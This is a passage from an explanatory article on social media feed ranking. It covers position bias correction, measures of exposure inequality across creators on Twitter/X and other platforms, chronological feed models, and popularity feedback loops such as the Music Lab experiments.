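Each term is correct on average at every rank, so the whole estimate is also correct on average, or unbiased. This holds only if the curve is correct and no rank has a propensity of zero. Showings without a like add nothing to the sum, so the calculation does not require knowing whether the user examined those posts. In 2026, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis still gave this formula as one of the two standard ways to estimate relevance.

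Being right on average is little comfort if individual estimates are wild. The variance of each term is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\frac{c_i}{v(r_i)}\right] = \frac{\rho}{v(r_i)} - \rho^2$$

Likes are rare, so the first part dominates. At a rank with a propensity of 0.25, a post needs about four times as many showings as at rank 1 for an equally precise estimate. With a propensity of 0.01, it needs about a hundred times as many, and a single accidental like counts as a hundred likes.

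Joachims and colleagues compared rankers trained with and without the weights on simulated clicks. More data didn't help the unweighted ranker, because its error came from bias. The weighted ranker kept improving until it was nearly as good as one trained on expert judgments. But with little data, the unweighted ranker did better because its estimates were less noisy.

Clipping is a compromise between the two. It replaces every propensity below some threshold *τ* with *τ*. With a threshold of 0.1, a like at a propensity of 0.01 counts as 10 instead of 100, and the variance falls by a factor of about 100. But the estimate for a post that has appeared only at that rank is, on average, a tenth of the true value. Raising the threshold to 1 removes the correction. In the simulations, clipping improved the results on small datasets. But it undervalues posts that have never had a high rank, which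 mostly hurts creators who start at the bottom of the feed.

The simulations also showed that overestimating small propensities was tolerable, much as clipping is, but underestimating them could make the ranker worse. Raw click rates lead to underestimates because they make the lower ranks look less visible than they are.

Weighting cannot correct for a post that never entered the feed, because it has no likes to weight. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Unbiased Ad Click Prediction for Position-aware Advertising Systems* that some methods for removing the position effect from displayed ads may introduce another selection bias.

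### When the logs cannot separate position from relevance

Sometimes no method can recover the position curve from the logs. Suppose post X appears only at ranks 1 and 2, with like rates of 6% and 3%, and post Y appears only at ranks 4 and 5, with 2% and 1%. We can tell that rank 2 gets half the attention of rank 1 and that rank 5 gets half the attention of rank 4, but we can't compare rank 4 with rank 1. If the posts are equally good, rank 4 gets a third of the attention of rank 1. If Y is half as good as X, rank 4 gets two thirds. Both explanations fit the logs perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not help us choose between them.

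Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, turned this into a general test. Each rank is a point, and a line joins two points if the same item has appeared at both ranks. The logs determine relevance, up to an overall scale that doesn't affect the order, if and only if the points form one connected network. Here, ranks 1 and 2 form one cluster and ranks 4 and 5 another. Showing X at rank 4 enough times to measure its like rate would connect them.

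The test also suggests a smaller experiment than shuffling everything, because one well-chosen swap per gap is enough. Moving a post that people often like between ranks that people often examine works best, because it produces more likes to count. A platform that can't experiment can merge two ranks by assuming they get equal attention, though this introduces some error. Chen and colleagues found a disconnected network in real search data. Disconnection becomes a bigger problem as models account for more causes of examination, such as the user's device or the neighbouring items, because each combination is a separate point to connect.

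Large platforms rarely show exactly the same post to the same kind of user at every rank, but Hager and colleagues proved that similar posts can stand in for identical ones. If posts with nearly the same features appear at different ranks, and the relevance model gives similar posts similar scores, a two-tower model can approximately separate position from relevance. In their simulations, it did so even when each search always returned the same order. The more features a model has, the fewer posts count as similar, so they advise using fewer features or a simpler relevance model when there is no randomised data.

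They also explain why two-tower models have performed worse when trained on the logs of better ranking systems. The quality of the old ranking makes no difference if the model can represent users' behaviour exactly and the data pass the test above. But when the model is wrong, a strong ranking makes the error worse because it keeps putting the posts that the model misjudges at the same ranks, and the position tower learns the error as if it were an effect of position.

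One cause is information that the old system had and the new model lacks. X, for example, lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so posts further down come disproportionately from strangers. If people like strangers' posts less, a new model without data on who follows whom would attribute the difference to rank.

Where a company can't add the missing information, Hager and colleagues suggest weighting each showing by the inverse of the probability that the old system put that post at that rank. This balances the mix of posts across ranks and is separate from the correction for examination. In simulations, the weighting reduced the error but did not remove it, and it had no effect when the order never varied. The simulated users clicked exactly as the two-tower model assumes, so the weighting may work less well on real logs.

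### What feeds gain from logged views

All these methods are difficult because search logs don't record which results the user examined. A feed that shows one post at a time mostly avoids this problem because the app can log views, as in Jeunen's study.

In the earlier example, a post got 120 likes at rank 1 and 30 at rank 5. If the log shows that 10,000 users viewed it at rank 1 and 2,500 at rank 5, the relative propensity is 2,500 / 10,000 = 0.25, with no need to look at likes. This estimate is also much more precise, because it rests on thousands of views instead of 30 likes. View counts also allow a check that search logs don't. The like rate among viewers is 1.2% at both ranks, as the position-based model predicts. A rate of 0.8% at rank 5 would mean that rank was also affecting how viewers reacted, or that different people were reaching that rank.

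The estimate of relevance still depends on 30 likes, so logged views don't make it much more precise. Some randomisation is also still needed, because the heavy scrollers who reach rank 50 may like posts more or less freely than other users, and scroll depth can depend on the posts themselves.

The gain is smallest in text feeds, where several posts share the screen and platforms still have to estimate examination.

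## How exposure adds up across creators

The effect of ranking position can even out over many sessions only if the order varies, so that a creator who ranks low in one session may rank high in another. When the same creators keep ranking highest, small differences in score become large differences in total exposure.

### Ten creators in the same order

Suppose ten creators post to the same audience. Their posts have relevance scores of 0.50, 0.49 and so on down to 0.41, and the system sorts them by score for every user in every session. Under the 1/*r* curve, their exposure is proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. These sum to about 2.93, so the first creator gets 1/2.93 = 34% of all exposure, the second gets 17% and the last gets 3.4%. The first creator's posts are only 1.2 times as relevant as the last one's, but they get ten times the exposure and about twelve times the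 likes.

Sorting uses only the order of the scores, so the shares would be the same if relevance ran from 0.500 down to 0.491, or if the first creator's posts had a relevance of 0.90. As a result, equal improvements in relevance can bring very different gains in exposure. Raising the second creator's relevance from 0.49 to 0.51 doubles their exposure, while raising the first creator's from 0.50 to 0.52 changes nothing.

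The outcome also depends on how steep the curve is. Under the logarithmic curve, the first creator would get 22% and the last 6.4%.

Posts with the same text can get very different exposure on Bluesky's custom feeds. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* compared identical posts by different authors, published within two hours of each other and competing in the same feed at the same moment. In a third of the 64,853 matched sets, one copy made the feed's top 50 and another did not. When a set had two copies, the better-ranked one received 66% of the exposure on average. The author's history on the feed partly explained the gap, but images, hashtags and other features of the posts did not.

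### When personalisation spreads the top ranks

Feeds rank creators differently for different users. If each of the ten creators ranks first for a tenth of users, second for another tenth and so on, each gets 10% of the total exposure, even though exposure within each session is as unequal as before. If half of users get the common order and the other half get these evenly mixed ones, the first creator gets 22% and the last gets 6.7%. Concentration therefore depends on how similar users' rankings are. They will be more similar if the system relies on signals that are the same for everyone, such as a post's total likes.

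Personalisation also can't equalise exposure when some tastes are more common than others. Suppose five of the creators post about football and five about chess, 90% of users want only football, and the rest want only chess. Even if the creators within each topic take turns at the top, each football creator gets 18% of all exposure and each chess creator gets 2%.

Varying the order of a list can limit how much attention concentrates on a few items, even without personalisation. *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* describes an experiment in which people recommended stories from lists in different orders. When the order was random, each story got votes in line with its appeal. A fixed order made the votes much more unequal because it kept directing attention to the same stories. Ranking by popularity also led to large inequality, since the order almost stopped changing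 after the first 50 users had made recommendations.

### The Lorenz curve, the Gini coefficient and the top 1% share

Researchers mostly describe concentration with tools that economists developed for income. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>* be the exposure of *n* creators, sorted from smallest to largest. The Lorenz curve gives the share of all exposure that goes to the bottom *k* creators:

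$$L\!\left(\frac{k}{n}\right) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i}$$

If every creator had the same exposure, the curve would be a straight diagonal, and the bottom half of creators would have half of the total exposure. In the ten-creator example, the bottom half has 22%.

The Gini coefficient turns the curve into one number:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{x}}$$

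The Gini coefficient of exposure is the average absolute difference between two creators' exposure, divided by twice the mean exposure *x̄*. In a large population, it equals twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal. The ten creators have a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for exposure but only 0.04 for relevance.

The top 1% share is the part of the total that goes to the highest hundredth of creators:

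$$S_{1\%} = 1 - L(0.99)$$

In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Twitter, compared seven such measures for use within the company. They rated the top 1% share best overall because it differed clearly between distributions and is easy to understand in a statement like "the top 1% of authors get 80% of impressions". A change in the Gini coefficient from 0.95 to 0.96 is harder for non-experts to interpret.

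### What these measures hide

All of these figures depend on who counts as a creator. Suppose 90 more people post and nobody sees any of their posts. The original ten have the same exposure as before, but the Gini coefficient jumps from 0.42 to 0.94. The top 1% is now one person, who has 34% of the total exposure.

Lazovich and colleagues included authors who got no engagement if the system had selected at least one of their tweets for someone's timeline. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) kept only people who had tweeted in every month of 2021, which removes most occasional users. A narrower population can look more equal still. *Political expression of academics on Twitter*, which covers about 99,000 academics, found that the top 5% of accounts received 30% of likes, which is far less concentrated than on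 Twitter as a whole.

The number of creators limits how high the Gini coefficient can be, even if everyone has some exposure. The maximum for *n* creators is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.9 for ten creators and 0.999 for a thousand. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) therefore divided each Reddit community's coefficient by the maximum for its size before comparing communities.

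In very unequal populations, the Gini coefficient is so close to 1 that large differences in concentration barely change it. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) reported Gini coefficients for views per video of 0.977 on Kuaishou and 0.959 on Bilibili, another Chinese video platform. Yet the top 0.1% of videos received 58.8% of views on Kuaishou and 28.9% on Bilibili.

A few accounts can also change the Gini coefficient substantially. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Excluding the top 0.1% of accounts, 16 in total, lowered it to 0.837.

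The time window affects measured inequality because creators can take turns in the top ranks. If the ten creators rotate through the ten ranks over ten days, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for each day but 0 for the whole period. A short window also gives zeros to people who didn't post during it. Continuing to count views after the window ends has less effect. When Lazovich and colleagues counted impressions of August's tweets up to October, the results hardly changed, since the average tweet gets most of its impressions within a few days.

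Engagement is usually more concentrated than exposure. The ten creators have a Gini coefficient of 0.45 for likes, compared with 0.42 for exposure, because the creators with the most exposure also have the most relevant posts. Outside researchers often have to measure engagement instead of exposure. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, counted likes and retweets partly because the impressions in their data were not public.

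None of the measures show which creators get the most exposure. If the most and least exposed creators swapped places, every measure would stay the same, even if the swap moved exposure from one social group to another.

### Twitter and X

Researchers know more about concentration on Twitter, now X, than on any other large platform. The three studies in the table cover different populations and count different things.

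| Study | Period and population | What it counted | Gini coefficient | Top 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Lerman | 2014, about 5,600 randomly chosen users | Followers | 0.94 | About 60% |
| | | Retweets received | 0.90 | About 50% |
| | | Mentions received | 0.91 | About 66% |
| Lazovich and colleagues | August 2021, over 100 million authors | Impressions | Above 0.95 | Almost 80% |
| | | Quote tweets received | Above 0.95 | Almost 90% |
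| Ye and colleagues | October–November 2024, recommendations to 120 test accounts | Rank-weighted appearances of recommended authors | Above 0.45 on average | Not reported |

*Attention Inequality in Social Media* (Zhu and Lerman, 2015) uses data collected before Twitter began ranking its main feed in 2016. It compares its results with US Gini coefficients of below 0.5 for income and around 0.8 for wealth. Posting on Twitter was much less concentrated than attention, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59.

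The 2021 study, which used Twitter's internal logs, provides the best evidence on impressions. It counted an impression whenever at least half of a tweet was on screen for half a second. The top 1% of authors received about 77% of impressions on tweets from accounts the reader followed. For some kinds of tweets from accounts the reader didn't follow, the figure was close to 99%, according to a summary by Lazovich (2022).

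The suggested explanation is that recommendations spread through the network of followers. For example, a reader might see a tweet because someone they follow liked it. Each new follower also gives an author access to that follower's followers, so the author's reach can grow faster than their follower count. The gap between recommended and followed tweets was widest among authors with few followers. A few of these authors were recommended widely, while most were hardly recommended at all.

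Part of the gap between 77% and 99% may come from how the study counted authors. It gave an author a zero for any source that brought them no impressions. A source that supplies few tweets can reach only a few of the 100 million authors, so it will look concentrated however it selects tweets.

### The audit of X during the 2024 election

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) studied X's feed using 120 accounts created for the purpose. Thirty followed nobody. The other ninety, in groups of thirty, followed left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced sets of news outlets and politicians. The accounts never liked or replied to anything. From 2 October to 19 November 2024, a program loaded each account's "For You" feed four times a day and saved 500 to 700 tweets each time, for a total of 9.79 million.

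For each test account, the researchers looked at authors who appeared in its feed but whom it didn't follow. They weighted each appearance by rank, added up the weights for each author, and calculated a Gini coefficient from the totals. The average coefficient was above 0.45 in all four groups. It was highest for right-leaning accounts, followed by balanced, left-leaning and neutral ones, and all differences between groups were statistically significant. The neutral accounts may have received the most varied recommendations because X had no information about their preferences.

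These coefficients are not comparable with Twitter's 0.95. They cover only authors who appeared at least once, which leaves out the millions with no exposure. They also measure concentration within one account's feed, while the 2021 study added up exposure across all readers. If each reader's feed favoured different authors, exposure could be concentrated in every feed but fairly even in total.

The position curve also lowers the figures. Ye and colleagues set it so that the top 20% of a feed gets 70% of attention, a ratio they took from research on how views divide among an account's videos on TikTok and YouTube. That research doesn't measure how attention falls with rank. In a feed of 500 tweets, their curve gives the tweet at rank 58 half the weight of the first, whereas 1/*r* gives it less than a fiftieth. A steeper curve would probably have produced higher coefficients, unless each author's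 tweets were spread evenly over the ranks.

### YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Bluesky

Other platforms release little data on how views are divided among creators, so most recent evidence is indirect. In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) compared engagement on X, YouTube and Gab, a much smaller network with loose moderation. To avoid coefficients near 1, they calculated the Gini coefficient on the logarithm of each user's engagement. They also used the median engagement per post in five-day windows, so that one viral post would not dominate. On all three platforms, a few users got most of the engagement, and concentration was broadly stable over time. Because the three have different owners, sizes and rules, this pattern suggests something other than one company's ranking is responsible. But many of the datasets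 covered a single topic, such as the war in Ukraine, and may not represent whole platforms.

On TikTok, follower counts matter less because most views come through the For You feed, which shows videos to people who don't follow the creator. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) describes a post's reach as only loosely tied to its author's followers. For *SILC* (2026), 100 TikTok users shared about six months of viewing history, which contained 3.9 million different videos. The videos' play counts still followed a Pareto distribution, in which a small number of videos have most of the plays. Plays could be less concentrated per creator than per video, because a creator's next video may do far worse than the last.

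The best recent evidence for Instagram and YouTube comes from creators' earnings on Patreon, where fans pay for extra content. Patreon does little to help creators find new audiences, so earnings there partly reflect attention won elsewhere. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025) analysed 104,719 Patreon creators in 2018, 2021 and 2024 and compared those who used only one social media platform. Earnings were more concentrated among creators on Instagram and YouTube than among those on Twitter. Typical earnings were also lower on Instagram and YouTube, according to *Rich get richer analyzing content creator earnings across large social media platforms*, a summary of the research. The researchers treat ranking as one plausible cause among several. Creators choose their platforms, and an audience for make-up videos may pay differently from one for political commentary.

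Bluesky began without the established audiences of older platforms. In *The Rise of Bluesky*, Seckin, Silva and colleagues (2025) tracked its follower network up to February 2025, when about 26 million accounts followed or were followed by at least one other account. The Gini coefficient of follower counts rose strongly when new users arrived after the US election of November 2024. Most of these new users could choose whom to follow from a network where some accounts were already well known.

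### What a chronological feed would do

Some of this inequality would exist without ranking by predicted engagement, because people differ in how many followers they have and how often they post. In *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines*, Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues (2018) modeled a feed as a queue to work out how much exposure posting alone would bring.

Suppose a feed shows posts from followed creators, newest first, and we look at the top *K* places. Creator *j* posts at random times at an average rate of Λ<sub>j</sub>, and all the creators the user follows post at a combined rate of Λ. Every new post pushes the others down one place. A post therefore drops out of the top *K* after *K* more posts have arrived, which takes *K*/Λ on average. According to Little's law, a general result about queues, the average number of items in a queue equals the rate at which they arrive times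 the average time they stay. The average number of *j*'s posts in the top *K* is

$$N_j = \Lambda_j \times \frac{K}{\Lambda}$$

If the accounts a user follows post 100 times a day in total, a creator who posts ten times a day will have an average of one post in the top ten, and a creator who posts once a day will have an average of 0.1 posts there.

A user may care only whether a creator appears at all. That probability is

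$$\pi_j = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{\Lambda_j}{\Lambda}\right)^{K}$$

The chance of appearing at least once is 65% for the frequent poster and 10% for the occasional one. Posting ten times as often brings ten times as many places but less than seven times the chance of appearing, because some of the extra posts appear in the same feed.

In this model, the position curve doesn't affect each creator's share of a user's exposure. The newest post and the tenth newest each come from creator *j* with probability Λ<sub>j</sub>/Λ, so every creator has the same mix of high and low ranks, and *j*'s share is Λ<sub>j</sub>/Λ. A steep curve gives some creators an advantage only if the system puts their posts higher more often than others'.

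A creator's total exposure in a chronological feed depends on how many followers they have and on their share of the posts in each follower's feed. Someone with 10,000 followers who posts five times a day will get about 50 times the exposure of someone with 1,000 followers who posts once a day, if their followers' feeds are equally busy. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed the same way, dividing each user's attention among followed accounts in proportion to how much they post. The model assumes that users open the app at times unrelated to when creators post, but in practice creators can gain exposure by posting when their followers are online.

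Hargreaves and colleagues compared Facebook with this baseline before the Italian election of March 2018. Six automated accounts followed the same 30 political pages, and five of the accounts also "liked" the pages of one political side each. A chronological feed would have shown all six much the same posts, but their feeds differed, most strongly at rank 1. There, more than 70% of the posts on the centre-left account came from pages it had liked. Even the account with no likes saw some pages more often than their posting rates would predict.

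A version of the model that let posts from liked pages stay in the feed longer explained 51% of the variation in how many of the top 30 places each page held, but only 13% at rank 1. Likes were therefore only part of how Facebook chose the top post.

### Ranked and chronological feeds compared

Two studies from early 2023 measured how much Twitter's ranking added to exposure inequality for real users. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) used a browser extension to record volunteers' feeds. For 463 volunteers, they compared how often each followed account tweeted with how often its tweets appeared in the feed. The average Gini coefficient was 0.72 for tweets published and 0.83 for tweets shown. The most active tenth of followed accounts wrote more than half of the tweets, while the most shown tenth received more than 70% of the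 impressions.

That rise of 0.11 probably overstates the effect of ranking. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts that each tweet once, and sees 20 of the tweets at random. The Gini coefficient is 0 for tweets published and 0.8 for tweets shown, although the selection favoured no account. Users see only a fraction of what the accounts they follow publish, so some of the measured increase would occur even with random selection.

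The same audit found that ranking helped small and quiet accounts as a group. Accounts with fewer than 576 followers had about twice as large a share of the timeline as of published tweets, while accounts with more than 110,000 followers had a share of the timeline about 10% smaller than their share of published tweets. Tweets from accounts that had averaged more than ten tweets a day appeared about 22% less than expected from their number. These results are compatible with the higher Gini coefficient if ranking shows a few small accounts often and the others rarely. The volunteers were self-selected and used Twitter on a computer, and this comparison left out tweets from accounts they didn't follow.

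In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used another team's data, which contained the ranked and chronological feeds of the same people, saved at the same time. They balanced the sample politically, which left 376 participants.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Different accounts shown to at least one participant | 22,900 | 11,800 |
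| Pairs of a participant and an account they were shown | 31,900 | 17,700 |
| Centralisation (how far the most-seen account exceeds the rest) | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Participants who were shown Elon Musk's account | 94 | 179 |
| Participants who were shown the second most-seen account | 74 | 68 |

The ranked feed nearly halved the number of different accounts that participants saw, mainly because each participant saw fewer of them, about 47 compared with 85 in the chronological feed. Overlap between participants' feeds changed little. The average account reached about 1.5 participants in the ranked feed and 1.4 in the chronological one.

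Efstratiou and colleagues attribute most of the rise in centralisation to Musk, who owned the platform, but exposure was also more concentrated among the accounts below him. The other nine accounts in each feed's top ten made up 1.3% of all participant–account pairs in the chronological feed and 2.4% in the ranked one. Only Musk and the US president's account were in both top tens. Commentators and entertainment accounts replaced the New York Times and the Associated Press in the ranked feed's top ten.

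Ranking does not have to increase concentration. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) simulated several kinds of feeds on networks with different follower patterns. When a few accounts had most of the followers, ordering posts by quality distributed impressions more equally than most of the other feeds. A feed that picks good posts from anyone depends less on follower counts, so it can pass over a famous account's weaker posts. How much this helps on a real platform depends on whether the ranking score measures quality or mostly reflects an existing audience.

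Comparisons like the one from 2023 are becoming harder to make. In November 2025, X began ranking its Following feed by algorithm too, according to a news article cited in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026). Researchers who want a chronological baseline must now reconstruct one from public posts and follower lists, as in the queue model.

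## How past exposure shapes later ranking

A feed ranks posts partly by users' past behavior, which itself depended partly on earlier rankings. A post near the top gets more views and therefore more likes. If the system uses those likes as a measure of quality, it puts the post, or the creator's next one, near the top again. Exposure can then become more unequal even if the quality of the posts doesn't change.

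### Two equally good posts

Suppose 10% of the users who examine post A like it, and the same is true of post B. The system has no record of either post, so it puts A at rank 1 and B at rank 2 by chance. Under the 1/*r* curve, 1,000 users examine A and 500 examine B over 1,000 sessions, so A gets 100 likes and B gets 50.

Posts A and B are equally good, but A started in the higher position and has 100 likes from 1,000 examinations, while B has 50 from 500. If the system ranks by raw likes, A stays on top, and after 10,000 sessions its lead has grown from 50 likes to 500. B would have had the same lead if it had started first. Dividing likes by examinations corrects for rank and removes the difference, since both posts have a rate of 10%.

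Ranking by raw likes can also keep a better post below a worse one. If 15% of users who examine B like it, B collects 75 likes per 1,000 sessions at rank 2 and still falls further behind the post at rank 1, which collects 100. Users lose out too, because the two posts get 175 likes in this order and would get 200 if they were swapped.

If exposure is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is rank, a post at rank *k* + 1 gains likes faster than the post above it only if it is more than (*k* + 1)/*k* times as relevant. The post at rank 2 must be more than twice as relevant as the one at rank 1, while the post at rank 10 must be only about 11% more relevant than the one at rank 9. Ranking by raw likes therefore gives the most protection to the top post, which also gets the most exposure.

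### Popularity bias in learned rankings

Large feeds rank posts by predicted engagement instead of total likes, so past exposure can affect ranking only through those predictions. The models learn from logged engagement, most of which goes to a small fraction of items. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* that models trained on such data tend to recommend popular items even more than the data justify, which is called popularity bias.

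Chen and colleagues found that Instagram's predictions correlate with posts' past results. The rank correlation between the predicted chance of a like and the post's past like rate was 0.46, and for taps on the creator's profile it was 0.60. These figures don't show how much of the correlation comes from bias, since good posts should have both a strong record and high predictions. But Chen and colleagues describe that record as "partly a product of the ranker".

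Inverse propensity weighting can reduce popularity bias, but platforms often can't observe the chance that a user was exposed to an item, so most methods estimate it from the item's popularity. Zhu and colleagues point out that this underestimates the exposure of little-seen items, which users may also find through friends or by exploring. If an item's true chance of exposure is 2% and the estimate is 0.5%, each like counts four times as much as it should.

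Most posts in a feed go out of date within days, which limits how long past exposure can raise a single post's ranking, but a creator's record lasts longer. A post that does well brings new followers, whose feeds are more likely to include the creator's next post. It also gives the system more evidence that people like the creator's work. This may be why a creator's history partly explained which of two identical posts ranked higher on Bluesky's custom feeds.

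### The Music Lab experiments

Because a platform's history happens only once, researchers can't easily tell from it whether a popular creator was better or luckier. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times. Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

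The site randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, and saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The experiment measured a song's quality by its downloads in the independent group.

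In the first experiment, with 7,149 participants, the site showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, with 7,192, it showed them in a single column, and people in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded song at the top. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The worlds also differed in which songs succeeded. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish at almost any rank.

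Both inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment. That fits the feedback loop, since a song that got a few early downloads also got a better position. But the layout changed along with the order, so their effects can't be separated. The participants also differed, with women making up 36% in the first experiment and 74% in the second. Salganik and Watts (2009) later found similar results with quite different participants, so the main findings probably don't depend on who took part.

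The download counts mostly affected which songs people tried. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and separated the decision to listen from the decision to download. Other people's choices influenced whether someone listened to a song but not whether they then downloaded it. In the terms used for feeds, popularity raised a song's exposure and left its relevance unchanged. Dividing by exposure can therefore work, since people who tried an unpopular song still judged it on its merits.

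### Whether a bad start lasts

In a later Music Lab study, published in 2008, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking partway through. They swapped the download counts and positions of the most and least downloaded songs, those of the second and second-last, and so on. People downloaded the weaker songs more than their quality warranted, but the better songs still gained ground, so popularity was not the only influence on downloads.

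Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, examined the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the weaker one. In every pair, the weaker song's advantage shrank before the study ended. Among the second half of participants, the original top song again had more downloads than the original bottom song, 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

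Van de Rijt argues that markets usually correct an inferior option's early lead, because the lead lasts only if new people choose the option at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but 95% of the first choosers happened to pick it. If newcomers go halfway between their own taste and the crowd, 55% of them choose A. The crowd has a large effect, but 55% is well below 95%, so A's share falls and the next group feels less pressure to choose it.

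Van de Rijt compared the ranking of songs in each world of the original Music Lab data with the independent group's ranking. The table shows the average correlation over the eight worlds. The benchmark is the correlation expected if people ignored popularity.

| | First half of downloads | Second half of downloads | Benchmark for the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
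| Songs ordered by downloads | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

When songs appeared in random order, popularity almost matched quality by the second half. When they were ordered by downloads, popularity had moved closer to quality but was still some way off, as one would expect if position slowed the correction. In one of those worlds, the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46, and a song that did only moderately well elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came first in all the other worlds.

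Salganik and colleagues measured differences in market share, while van de Rijt looked at whether the better option ends up ahead, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A feedback loop can keep better options ahead of worse ones and still turn small differences between them into large ones. The ten creators in the earlier example faced this kind of inequality.

Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment, in which 5,068 people made seven choices between pairs such as two wallpapers or two pieces of music. The less preferred option started with about 93% of the displayed votes, but the preferred option regained the majority in all seven cases.

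The result changed when popularity also controlled what people could see. In an extra condition, each newcomer saw only the options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked. If both had picked A, the newcomer automatically got A. Let *x* be A's share of past choices and *p* the chance that someone who sees both options picks A. The chance that the next choice is A is then

$$x^2 + 2x(1-x)\,p$$

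When everyone sees both options and option A starts with a 93% share, its share grows only if more than 93% of newcomers choose it. When exposure follows popularity, A's share grows if more than half of the people who see both options choose it. In two cases, people who saw both options picked the inferior one 54% and 55% of the time, and it kept its lead for good.

A feed is somewhere between the two conditions. Music Lab participants could scroll to any of the 48 songs, but a feed that selects 35 posts from thousands leaves most of them out of reach. Van de Rijt's correction depends on people finding the better option, so it should be weakest for posts that never enter the feed.

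### Ranking by likes per view

If ranking by raw popularity feeds the loop between exposure and rank, ranking by likes per view should weaken it. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues tested this in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2017). Each of 1,621 people chose one of ten science stories to read and could then recommend it. One version ordered the stories by number of recommendations and another by recommendations per reader. Both showed how many recommendations each story had.

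Each version ran in four separate worlds of about 100 people. The worlds differed significantly less when stories were ranked by recommendations per reader. These worlds were about as similar to one another as worlds with a random order and no visible counts, although the study was too small to rule out a difference. Ranking by this measure made success more predictable, but popular stories still pulled ahead of the others.

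The design favoured this result because Abeliuk and colleagues calculated recommendations per reader from all the worlds together, which gave the stories the same order in every world at any moment. The popularity rankings used each world's own counts and could differ between worlds. Some of the gain in predictability may therefore come from pooling the data.

### Posts and creators without a record

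Likes per view is a reliable measure only when a post has enough views. A post that 10% of users like has a 12% chance of getting no likes from its first 20 viewers. If the system then drops it, the post gets no more views and its estimated like rate stays too low. A post that happens to get many early likes is shown to more people, and the extra views soon bring its estimated like rate down to the true one. Lasting errors are therefore mostly underestimates, and they mostly affect posts that few people have seen.

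Measuring a 10% like rate to within about two percentage points takes around 900 examinations. If the probability that a user examines a post at rank *r* is 1/*r*, a post at rank 1 gets these in 900 sessions, but a post at rank 20 needs 18,000. A low rank therefore reduces a post's likes and slows the collection of evidence that could move it up.

Exploration traffic is exposure that a platform gives to posts mainly to learn how good they are. The platform can set aside some places in the feed for posts with few views, or add to each post's estimated like rate a bonus that shrinks as the post gets more views. Suppose the bonus is twice the standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. An established post with 100 likes from 1,000 views scores 10% + 1.9% = 11.9%. A new post with 3 likes from 40 views scores 7.5% + 8.3% = 15.8% and ranks higher. If the new post's like rate is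 still 7.5% after 1,000 views, its score falls to 9.2% and it ranks below the established post.

Test exposure matters more for new creators than for new posts by established ones. A system can guess how an established creator's next post will do from the earlier ones, and the creator's followers provide a first audience. A newcomer has no earlier posts or followers and must rely on strangers. The choice of test audience also matters, because a good post about chess may fail with its first 40 viewers if they all follow football.

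It is less clear how long the benefit of an early push lasts. Van de Rijt describes an earlier experiment on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, in which he and colleagues gave zero, one or four donations to projects that had none. Projects given four donations went on to receive about eight times as many as those given none, but only 1.9 times as many as those given one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups did not differ in how many projects reached their funding goal. The first sign of support seems to matter most, but it may not be enough for lasting success.

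A larger test by Muchnik and colleagues covered more than 100,000 comments on a site similar to Reddit. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, comments that started with one random upvote were more likely to get further upvotes. Comments that started with a downvote got more downvotes but also more upvotes, which roughly cancelled the harm. Both experiments added visible support, whereas exploration traffic adds views, so they are only indirect evidence of how exploration traffic affects a new creator.

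### The Instagram experiment

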